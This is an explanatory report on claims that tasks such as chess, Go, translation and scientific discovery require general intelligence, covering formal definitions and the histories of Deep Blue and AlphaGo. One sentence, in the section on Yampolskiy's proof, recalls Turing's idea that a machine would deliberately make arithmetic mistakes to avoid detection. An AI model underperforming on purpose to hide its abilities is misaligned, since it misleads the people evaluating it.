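# AI-complete tasks: claims that a problem needs general intelligence, and how they have fared

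## What it means to call a task AI-complete

A task is AI-complete if no system can do it at human level without general intelligence, meaning competence across many unrelated kinds of problem. An AI-completeness claim is an assertion by a named person or group that a given task is AI-complete. In 1979, for example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter forecast that a program able to beat every human at chess would be generally intelligent, not just a chess player. People have also made such claims about Go, translation, question answering and image understanding, and some now make one about scientific discovery. If the claim about scientific discovery is right, nobody will automate science without first building a general intelligence; otherwise, more limited systems might do it, perhaps sooner.

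The term "AI-complete" is informal and newer than many of the claims it describes. Hofstadter, for example, did not use it. In this report, calling a task AI-complete means claiming, in whatever words, that a machine could do it only by being generally intelligent.

### Where the term comes from

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT, is credited with coining "AI-complete" on the basis of a footnote in Mallery (1988), which names her as the first to use the term but gives no date. The paper, *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, surveyed computer models of foreign-policy decisions and remarked in passing that getting computers to understand natural-language text is AI-complete, so a full solution might be a long way off. The footnote explains the term by analogy with NP-completeness. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, the NP-complete problems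 are a large family in which a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all. Similarly, Mallery wrote, an AI-complete problem is as difficult as the central problem of AI, which he took to be making computers as intelligent as people.

The word "full" is important in Mallery's remark. He had co-developed RELATUS, a program that could already analyse more than a hundred pages of English if the text kept to a restricted, literal form. In those pages, players of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect, explained their moves. Mallery saw no conflict between this and his remark. A limited program may handle a restricted version of a task while the unrestricted version remains AI-complete, and disputes over whether a claim has failed are often about which version the machine has done.

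The term was in use by March 1987, when it appeared in Erik Mueller's doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. Mueller had written a program called DAYDREAMER, which *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) describes as a generator of imagined scenarios that draws on a memory of past experiences. In the thesis he called daydreaming "one more AI-complete problem", which suggests his readers already knew of others. He reasoned that a solution to any one problem in AI would solve all the others. Progress since then gives grounds for doubt. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* imagines a future in which software performs standard tasks such as classification perfectly, and concludes that perfection at one of them does not obviously help even with closely related tasks.

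In March 1991 the term "AI-complete" entered *The Jargon File*, a glossary of hacker slang from several computing subcultures (Raymond, 1991). The Jargon File's *AI-complete* (1993) states that a solution to such a problem "presupposes" the synthesis of a human-level intelligence. Its two examples are seeing as well as a human and using a natural language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problem seemed to require, although both may look like modules that engineers could build separately. Cool Jargon of the Day (1996) and the Jargon File's *AI-complete* (2003) repeat this text, changing nothing of substance except the year after "so far", and over that decade the only evidence for the claim was that nobody had yet succeeded.

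Stuart Shapiro, a computer scientist at Buffalo, used the term in a more formal setting, an encyclopedia entry, in 1992. In a later revision of that entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, he calls a research area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He lists natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics, which make up most of the field as he described it.

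### Difficulty, impossibility and the need for general intelligence

Calling a task AI-complete is easy to confuse with calling it hard. Factoring a very large number is hard for every ordinary computer, but no one expects a factoring machine to need common sense. The Jargon File's entry mixes the two ideas. It defines the term by human-level intelligence, then adds that an AI-complete problem is, in other words, "just too hard". *AI-complete*, a glossary page on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that writers mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. So when a researcher calls a task AI-complete in the introduction to a paper, that is weak evidence that the researcher thought it required general intelligence.

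Some philosophers have defended a much stronger thesis, that there are things no machine can do. John Lucas argued for it in 1961 from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true even though the machine cannot prove it, so no machine is equivalent to a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at book length. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued instead that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for what is relevant, which programmers cannot spell out as rules. He was mainly criticizing rule-following programs, so his thesis is less sweeping than Lucas's. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, takes the opposite side from all three and asks whether, and to what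 extent, cognition is computable.

People who call a task AI-complete think that a machine could do it if the machine had general intelligence, which Lucas and Penrose deny. Any machine that does the task refutes the thesis that no machine can, but it refutes the AI-completeness claim only if it lacks general intelligence. A failed prediction of impossibility is therefore not necessarily a failed AI-completeness claim.

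### Needing general intelligence and proving it

Shapiro uses "equivalent" for more than one relation between an area of AI and general intelligence. He writes that intelligent robots must adapt to new circumstances, so they must be able to solve problems and learn, which implies that robotics needs broad abilities. He argues in the other direction about learning, saying that an ultimate learning machine, once built, would go on to acquire general intelligence. If so, learning would lead to general intelligence, but it does not follow that a machine must already be generally intelligent in order to learn. For vision he asserts both directions, provided that "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough, and even then he says only that general intelligence may be needed.

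People also confuse the claim that a task needs general intelligence with the claim that doing the task would prove general intelligence. If a task does need general intelligence, anything that succeeds at it must have general intelligence. But success can be a reliable sign of general intelligence in one population and not in another, so its reliability in one population does not show that the task needs general intelligence.

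Solving first-year calculus problems is very good evidence of general intelligence in a person, but it doesn't require general intelligence. A student who can solve integration problems can also read a newspaper, follow an argument and plan a journey. James Slagle's program SAINT, written in the early 1960s, could not read a newspaper, but Shapiro describes it as the first program to solve integration problems at the level of first-year students.

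Many AI-completeness claims probably began because the only strong chess players and competent translators anyone had met were people, who had all the other human abilities. It was natural to suppose that playing chess or translating well depended on those other abilities.

### Narrow systems, general systems and general methods

SAINT was a narrow system, one that could do a single task or a small family of tasks and nothing else. The best-known narrow systems of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. Mallery wrote that they had between 300 and 15,000 rules and worked only in small, well-defined parts of a field. They failed abruptly in situations their programmers had not anticipated and could not recover, a weakness researchers called brittleness.

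A general system, by contrast, can do many unrelated tasks well without anyone rebuilding it for each. People are the standard example. The strongest candidates among machines are large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A single model can translate a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form.

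A general *method* is a learning or search procedure that can produce systems for many tasks, even if each resulting system is narrow. Engineers can use the same training procedure to make one network that reads X-rays and another that transcribes speech, though neither network can do the other's task. A general method can also be weak. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which searched for a path of steps from a starting state to a goal and could in principle take on problems in any subject. Three decades later, Mallery judged that it offered a highly general framework but could practically solve only the simplest problems, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. When a general method produces a narrow program, such as one that plays a single game, people may disagree about whether the result is a step towards general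 intelligence because some are judging the method and others the program.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies and whether current models have reached it. The collection *Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges in its preface that "general intelligence" is not a fully well-defined term. It loosely describes such systems as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and being able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. Mallery had found the same difficulty in 1988, when many leading figures in AI declined to give a working definition of intelligence. Claims that a task is AI-complete are vague for the same reason, so two people can agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether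 it refutes such a claim.

Researchers usually test what a program can do on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems with one another and with people. A high score is evidence that a system can do the underlying task, though the items may be easier or more uniform than the task is in practice.

Some tasks also come with a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer automatically. A program can apply the rules of chess to determine whether a position is checkmate, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language. No such procedure exists for a translated poem, so someone has to read it. With a verifier, a machine can make millions of attempts and learn from the results without waiting for a human judge, so a system with few other abilities may become very good at the task.

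### The AI effect

Commercial software developed after SAINT could do far more calculus, but Shapiro says many people no longer regard it as a product of AI research. This is the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. Each time a program did something new, critics replied that what it did was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. According to Shapiro, this habit leaves AI with only its failures, while its successes become other branches of computer science. Mallery saw the same thing happen to techniques, which begin with an almost mystical aura in the laboratory and end as ordinary tools.

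People in AI often describe the AI effect as critics unfairly moving the goalposts. Sometimes they are right, but the critics may also have learned something. Anyone who believed that integration required a thinking being, and then saw how SAINT did it, had good reason to give up that belief and keep their old idea of thinking. On that reading, the AI effect occurs when people who thought a task was AI-complete learn that it isn't. The effect also makes the record of such claims harder to reconstruct, since people who have dropped a belief tend to forget that they held it.

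### The track-record argument

Someone who doubts that science needs general intelligence can appeal to this history. The track-record argument has five premises:

1. Competent people claimed that certain tasks need general intelligence.
2. Machines have since solved those tasks.
3. The systems that solved them were not generally intelligent.
4. These cases fairly represent all AI-completeness claims.
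5. Scientific discovery resembles these tasks in the respects that matter.

Therefore scientific discovery probably does not need general intelligence either.

Premises 2 and 3 refute a past claim only in combination. If a general system was the first to translate well, the claim that translation needs general intelligence still stands, and may even look vindicated. Because people use "AI-complete" loosely, a quotation containing the term is not enough to establish premise 1. The step from past claims to the present one depends on premises 4 and 5. A list of famous failed claims will leave out claims about tasks that machines still cannot do, which have not failed. Discovery may also lack the feature that made chess tractable, such as a reliable verifier that takes little compute to run.

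Even if all five hold, the conclusion is only that a system probably doesn't need general intelligence to do the work of a scientist. Discovery could still be hard, and a general system could still be the first to do that work.

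## Attempts at a formal definition

The "complete" in "AI-complete" comes from complexity theory, where the word has an exact definition and calling a problem complete requires a proof. Several researchers have since tried to define "AI-complete" in the same way. If anyone had managed this for scientific discovery, a proof would settle whether discovery needs general intelligence, and there would be little reason to argue from past cases.

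### Completeness in complexity theory

Complexity theorists sort problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. A "problem" to them is a family of questions, such as whether a given set of cities has a round trip shorter than a given limit, with no cap on the number of cities. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n². Exponential growth is much faster. Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) gives the example of a program that takes 2ⁿ hours, or about 43 days when n is 10 and about 120 years when n is 20.

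The class P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The round-trip problem is in NP because a proposed trip can be checked by adding up its distances, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a trip. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question.

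A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match reduces to satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Each country gets three statements, that it is red, that it is green and that it is blue. The conditions are that at least one of the three statements is true for every country, and that no two neighbouring countries are both red, both green or both blue. The map has a valid colouring exactly when all these conditions can be true together, so anyone with a fast method for satisfiability also has one for colouring maps. This reduction shows that satisfiability is at least as hard as map colouring, but it does not show the reverse.

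A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is hard for NP but not complete, because no algorithm can solve it.

Stephen Cook used the definition of NP to prove in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed solutions, and a logical formula can describe that program's run step by step, so that satisfying the formula amounts to finding a solution the program accepts. The proof therefore applied to every problem in NP, including those nobody had thought of yet. Because reductions can be chained, theorists could then show that another problem was hard by reducing satisfiability to it. By 1972, Richard Karp had listed 21 NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast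 algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Yampolskiy's human oracle

An oracle, in complexity theory, is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind on request. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, put people in that role. His human oracle takes in a string of data and returns a string in reply. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve, and a problem is AI-complete if

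1. it is an AI problem, and
2. some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.

A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it. A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with an oracle for some AI problem.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test is an AI problem because people can, by definition, produce humanlike conversation. He converts any other AI problem into the test by giving the machine the problem's input as a question and treating the correct output as the answer the judge expects. Copying out a question takes almost no time, so the conversion takes polynomial time.

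He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, provided that questions may refer back to earlier ones. Without that condition, he thought, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already do the task. Question answering reduces in turn to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can read the questions aloud, a step he credits to earlier work. The Turing test also reduces to programming, because one can set the assignment "write a program that replies to this remark as an average person would". But nobody knows whether people can complete every programming assignment, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test, so he calls programming AI-hard rather than AI-complete. Yampolskiy (2013) repeated the proof about the Turing test in a book chapter.

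That proof has a gap. A machine passes the test by being indistinguishable from a person, and most people, if asked to prove a difficult theorem, will say they have no idea how. A machine that gave the same answer would pass but would be useless as a substitute for HumanBest. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) recalls Turing's suggestion that the machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified. Replacing HumanBest with HumanAverage mostly repairs the proof, but the test is then complete only for what an average person can do, which leaves out most of science.

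### Chess and conversation

Chess is easy to reduce to the Turing test, because the judge can describe the position, say whose turn it is, and ask for a good move. A machine that could answer every question as well as the best-informed person would therefore play excellent chess. This reduction doesn't show whether chess needs general intelligence, since noughts and crosses reduces to the test in the same way.

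To show that chess is AI-complete, someone would have to convert an arbitrary remark, such as "Why did your sister leave Madrid?", into chess positions whose best moves could be decoded into a sensible reply. Nobody has shown how to do this. Yampolskiy thinks it is clearly impossible, because a starting position can encode only a limited amount of information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so the arrangement of the pieces carries at most 237 bits, or about thirty characters of ordinary computer text. A reduction could avoid this limit by using many positions in turn. A more basic obstacle is that ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a fixed table could in principle list the best move in each. Complexity theorists ignore fixed amounts of time and memory, however large, so they would consider ordinary chess, and anything that reduced to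 it, trivial.

Theorists avoid this by letting the board grow without limit. The mathematician Timothy Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, remarked that chess and Go then seem to belong to a higher complexity class than proving theorems, once one bounds the sizes involved. On a big enough board, a position can encode the search for a proof. Chow nonetheless conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can comfortably follow is AI-complete. The two points are compatible because claims about chess have always concerned the game people play, and a program that plays superbly on 64 squares cannot use the much larger boards needed for such encodings.

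Chow defined a problem as AI-complete if the methods used to build a machine that solves it could also be used to build a machine that solves any other problem requiring intelligence. He pointed out that this is not quite a reduction, because the first machine might be useless for the second problem. Under this definition, a program that could only play Go would be evidence that Go is AI-complete if the method used to build it also worked for all other problems requiring intelligence. Yampolskiy's definition concerns general systems rather than general methods, so the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same achievement.

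### Counting the human's share

An earlier paper, Shahaf and Amir's *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), describes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that can consult a human. In the simplest version the human answers instantly. In others, as Yampolskiy describes them, the human takes time, is right only with a certain probability, or performs better when paid.

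The work a procedure requires is expressed as a pair, with the human's share first and the machine's second. Šekrst reports that for converting an image of text into machine-readable characters, the human's share is probably constant however long the text is, while the machine's grows polynomially. For a Turing test lasting n sentences, both shares grow in proportion to n if the human remembers the conversation. If the machine must resend the whole history before each reply, it transmits one sentence, then two, then three, so its share grows as n². The human's share also grows as n² if reading time is counted.

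Shahaf and Amir offered this partly as a way to measure progress, and it is a sensible one. When engineers automate more of a task, the first number in the pair, the human's share of the work, falls. But the pair for the Turing test describes a procedure in which a person does the talking. A program that could talk for itself would reduce the human's share to zero, and the pair does not show whether such a program would have to be generally intelligent.

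### No condition for membership

Cook could reduce every problem in NP to satisfiability because every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed solutions. AI problems, in Yampolskiy's sense, have no comparable shared feature. They include recognising a tune, winning at noughts and crosses and consoling a friend, and nobody has a mathematical description of human ability that could show what such tasks have in common. The only way to reduce them all to a single problem is to pass each one on unchanged, which works only if that single problem accepts arbitrary questions. Proving that the Turing test is complete therefore comes close to restating the rule that the judge may ask anything. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) complain more broadly that AI researchers choose tasks case by case, with no general theory of how one task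 relates to another.

One could instead limit the class to problems that require human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy reports that Demasi and colleagues did this in 2010, under the name "AGI-bound". Groppe and Jain (2024), in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems*, likewise call a problem AI-complete if a machine needs artificial general intelligence to match people at it, and add that existing systems solve only restricted versions. This definition is much closer to what people usually mean, but to apply it one must already know which tasks need general intelligence.

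John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied to Chow's post the next day. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, thought the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". As a candidate, he proposed deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Anyone who could do that, and also find examples for statements that something exists, could solve any problem expressible in that logic. However, no algorithm can decide validity for every sentence. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, answered that the candidate looked AI-hard but would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that computers cannot. Similarly, the halting problem is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because it is not in NP.

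Even a proper reduction between two AI tasks would guarantee less than one in complexity theory, where reductions preserve exact answers. A vision system that is right about 95 per cent of ordinary photographs may be wrong about every image produced by converting another problem into pictures, because those images would look nothing like ordinary photographs. Šekrst suggests that a machine might reach human-like intelligence without solving AI-complete problems exactly, just as people find good routes for a travelling salesman without solving that problem exactly. She may well be right, but an inexact solution to one AI-complete problem would not guarantee solutions to the others.

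### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge might type at any point in an hour-long conversation. It would pass any one-hour Turing test by looking up the answers. Block held that such a machine has no intelligence of its own, so passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. Claude Shannon and McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956.

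In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts the logical point but disputes its importance. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a judge has ten reasonable choices for each of a hundred words, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ branches, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shieber argues that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a machine that passes must be producing replies it has not memorised. Passing by luck is no more plausible. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions sensibly, its chance of getting more than three quarters of k random questions right is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

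Shieber's defence works for open-ended questioning that the machine's builders could not foresee, but not for a fixed list of a thousand questions, which a machine could pass with a table of a thousand answers. Restricted conversation is vulnerable too. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that chose from a long list of canned replies, won an annual Turing-test contest three times. Even if unrestricted conversation were proved AI-complete, one could therefore infer very little about a system from its passing one particular test of conversation.

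### Translation, vision and discovery

Yampolskiy lists machine translation, vision, dreaming and foreign policy as problems that are probably AI-complete, though nobody has proved it yet. His source for translation is a Wikipedia article.

One can sketch a reduction from answering yes/no questions to translation. Take the English text "Anna bought the vase if 7,919 is a prime number, and the lamp if it is not. It was expensive." A vase is masculine in French and a lamp is feminine, so a translator has to know whether 7,919 is prime (it is) to choose the pronoun in the second sentence. Any yes/no question could replace the arithmetic, so a translator who always chose the right pronoun could answer them all. But no professional translator meets that standard, and a sensible one would reword such a sentence or write to the author. The sketch therefore concerns a stricter task than the one in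 the AI-completeness claim, which is to translate as well as a person does. A similar reduction works for vision if one photographs a written question and counts answering it as part of interpreting the picture. Shapiro's proviso that "interpreting" be taken broadly enough allows this.

Scientific discovery is not on Yampolskiy's list. By his reasoning about programming, it could be at most AI-hard, because nobody knows whether people can solve every open scientific problem, and so it would fail the first condition. Someone might try to prove that it is AI-hard by setting the research problem "find out how an average person would reply to this remark". That proof would apply to science as a whole, including the study of human conversation, but it would not show whether a narrow system could make discoveries in chemistry or number theory.

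Defenders of the term may feel that formal analysis takes a nickname too seriously. Mallery used it in passing, Chow called it "imprecise but suggestive", and most researchers have used it only to mean that a problem looks very hard. One formal definition includes this kind of judgement. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues wanted problems that would keep automated programs out of websites. They counted an AI problem as hard if no current program could solve it to a given standard and AI researchers agreed that finding one would be hard. That definition is reasonable for security designers, who can switch to another problem when a program succeeds.

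The defence describes the history fairly, but it leaves an AI-completeness claim with no more authority than the experience of whoever makes it. The formal work supports only the claim that a machine able to answer any question as well as people do could also do any task that can be put to it as a question. It gives no reason to think that a machine able to translate, see or make discoveries as well as people do could also do all those tasks. When a narrow system does something that experts had called AI-complete, it shows that the experts misjudged the task, but it doesn't disprove any theorem. No theorem rules out a narrow system that does science either, so the argument that science needs general intelligence has to rest on what scientists do and on how well such judgements have held up before.

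## Chess and Go

The best-known failed claims of AI-completeness are about chess and Go, but fewer people made such claims than one might expect. Some of the remarks that now look foolish predicted only that machines would take a long time to win, and some people expected all along that machines could win with a fast enough search.

### What people said about chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) observed that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. He expected an ordinary computer with the right program to play "a tolerably good game", and he did not say that it would need any ability besides chess. He chose chess partly because its rules and goal are exact.

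Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made a more ambitious claim in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were describing what the builders would have understood, not what else the machine could do. The three were writing a chess program themselves, and nobody expected it to hold a conversation. Their claim comes closest to Timothy Chow's later definition of AI-completeness, which concerns methods rather than machines.

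They also expected to succeed soon. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Their program, NSS, searched for good moves and used rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number it had to explore, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*. Simon's forecast was thirty years too early. He underestimated the difficulty of the problem, whereas a mistaken claim of AI-completeness overestimates it.

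In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that people had once put a computer chess champion ten years away, and that ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that programs able to beat everyone at chess might come, but that they would be "programs of generalintelligence" rather than chess programs. They would be as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Hofstadter labelled this a speculation, but it is still an AI-completeness claim, because he named a task and a standard and said that only a generally intelligent program could meet that standard.

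His reason was that he regarded chess as a creative activity like composing or writing, with no upper limit on excellence, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996). In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis connected the forecast to the book's main theme, the ability to step outside a system and reason about it from above. Davis also recalled that the forecast had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.

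Others thought that computing power would be enough to beat the best players. *ComputerChess History*, written after Garry Kasparov had decisively beaten Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, predicted that fast hardware and sophisticated software would inevitably defeat him within a few years. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that he had told his introductory AI class a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He was wrong about the date, but he had not said that chess needed general intelligence. Hofstadter's claim was thus one of several informed opinions, and the field never agreed on it.

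### How Deep Blue played

Shannon's paper already contained most of the method that beat Kasparov. He estimated that chess allows about 10¹²⁰ different games, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to look only a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning. For that estimate, Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. His example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

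The program combines these numbers using minimax, a procedure that assumes each side will play its best move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search but examines fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that the first move it considers for White is worth +1. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines leaves White at −7. It can skip the other replies to that move, because Black already has one that makes it worse for White than the first move. If the program examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to roughly the square root of the full number. With 35 choices at every turn, a search fourteen moves deep (seven by each side) would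 reach about 4 × 10²¹ positions without pruning, but about 6 × 10¹⁰ with ideal pruning.

Shannon also described a selective strategy, in which the program follows only the moves that look promising. This is closer to how people play, and early programmers preferred it. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programs that examined every move overtook the selective ones in the 1970s, when computers became fast enough. Simon later said he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would enable computers to match people.

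Deep Blue took this approach much further. Its designers at IBM, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). Thirty processors searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to 480 chips built only for chess. The chips searched the last few moves and evaluated the positions they reached. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of the weights by hand. In the 1997 match the machine examined 126 million positions a second on average. In three minutes it could search every line about twelve moves deep, counting both sides' moves, and forcing lines much deeper. It also had a library of openings and tables of solved endgames.

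Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match, in February 1996, and lost the second 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, in which it gave up a pawn for no return that Kasparov could calculate. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time, he called this a wonderful and extremely human move. A person would have had to judge whether the sacrifice was worth making. Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue did not need to make that judgment, because it had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back.

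Deep Blue, a very narrow system, beat the strongest chess player in the world without any of the general intelligence that Hofstadter had thought necessary. McDermott pointed out that it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or discuss the game it had just won. According to Davis, it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

### Why the same method failed at Go

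In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported that computers were nowhere near mastering Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the paper that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

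Hut's remark only forecasts a long wait, though it is sometimes treated as a failed AI-completeness claim. The reporter came much closer to making one. He wrote that even a decent Go program would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence, and that victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Strictly, he called victory a sign of such AI without claiming that winning required it. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, made a claim about method when he said that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program had to "play smart like a person".

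Fotland's complaint about brute force was sound. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess. The New York Times calculated that a chess program searching fourteen moves deep, with pruning, might examine 50 or 60 billion positions, which Deep Blue could do in four or five minutes. The same search in Go would cover about ten thousand trillion positions and take a year and a half per move at Deep Blue's speed.

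A faster computer would not have been enough, because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go. The computer scientist Hans Berliner told the paper that in a chess game between champions, losing one pawn decides the result perhaps 99 per cent of the time, so a program that mostly counts pieces will be right fairly often. In Go, a player can lose a battle at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere. Counting territory is misleading too, since a single stone may leave a large group surrounded and turn it into a loss. Experts could look at a group and sense whether it was alive, meaning that the opponent could not capture it, but they could not state their judgement as a rule. Programs were weak even on the nine-by-nine board that beginners use, where a player does not have many more choices than in chess, so the number of possible moves cannot have been the only problem.

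Programmers tried to write down the experts' knowledge anyway. Fotland's program recognised about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to cut the 200 or so possible moves down to five or ten. This was the kind of selective search that Simon had favoured for chess, but the program still lost to ordinary club players.

From 2006, Go programs improved faster with a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, a program plays many games from it to the end with partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. One random game means almost nothing, but a move that wins 60 per cent of ten thousand such games is probably better than one that wins 45 per cent. The method needs no evaluation function, because a finished game of Go is easy to score, unlike an unfinished one. A decade after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's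 *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, thought that randomness might finally let machines master the game, though professionals were still well ahead. That year one of the best programs, Crazy Stone, lost a match on even terms to a strong German amateur.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, kept the tree search and added neural networks that had learned to judge moves and positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the system.

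1. They trained a policy network, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It learned to predict the human player's move 57 per cent of the time.
2. They let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it so that moves from games it had won became more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
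3. They had the improved copy generate another 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from the position alone. Taking many positions from the same game had led the network to memorise results instead of learning to judge.
4. They combined the networks in a search. The program repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

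Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. At first the choice depends mostly on the policy network, so a move it rates at 40 per cent starts with forty times the bonus of a move it rates at 1 per cent. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and Q counts for more. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout to the end of the game, and uses that average to update Q for every move that led there. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

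The policy network made the number of moves manageable, because the search hardly examined those the network rated unlikely. The value network was the evaluation function that programmers had been unable to write.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo's policy network put the probability of a human playing its 37th move in the second game at about one in ten thousand. Its search had found a good move that imitating human players alone would have missed. Amateurs have since found ways to beat other programs of this kind. This affects whether Go counts as solved, but not whether AlphaGo was a general system.

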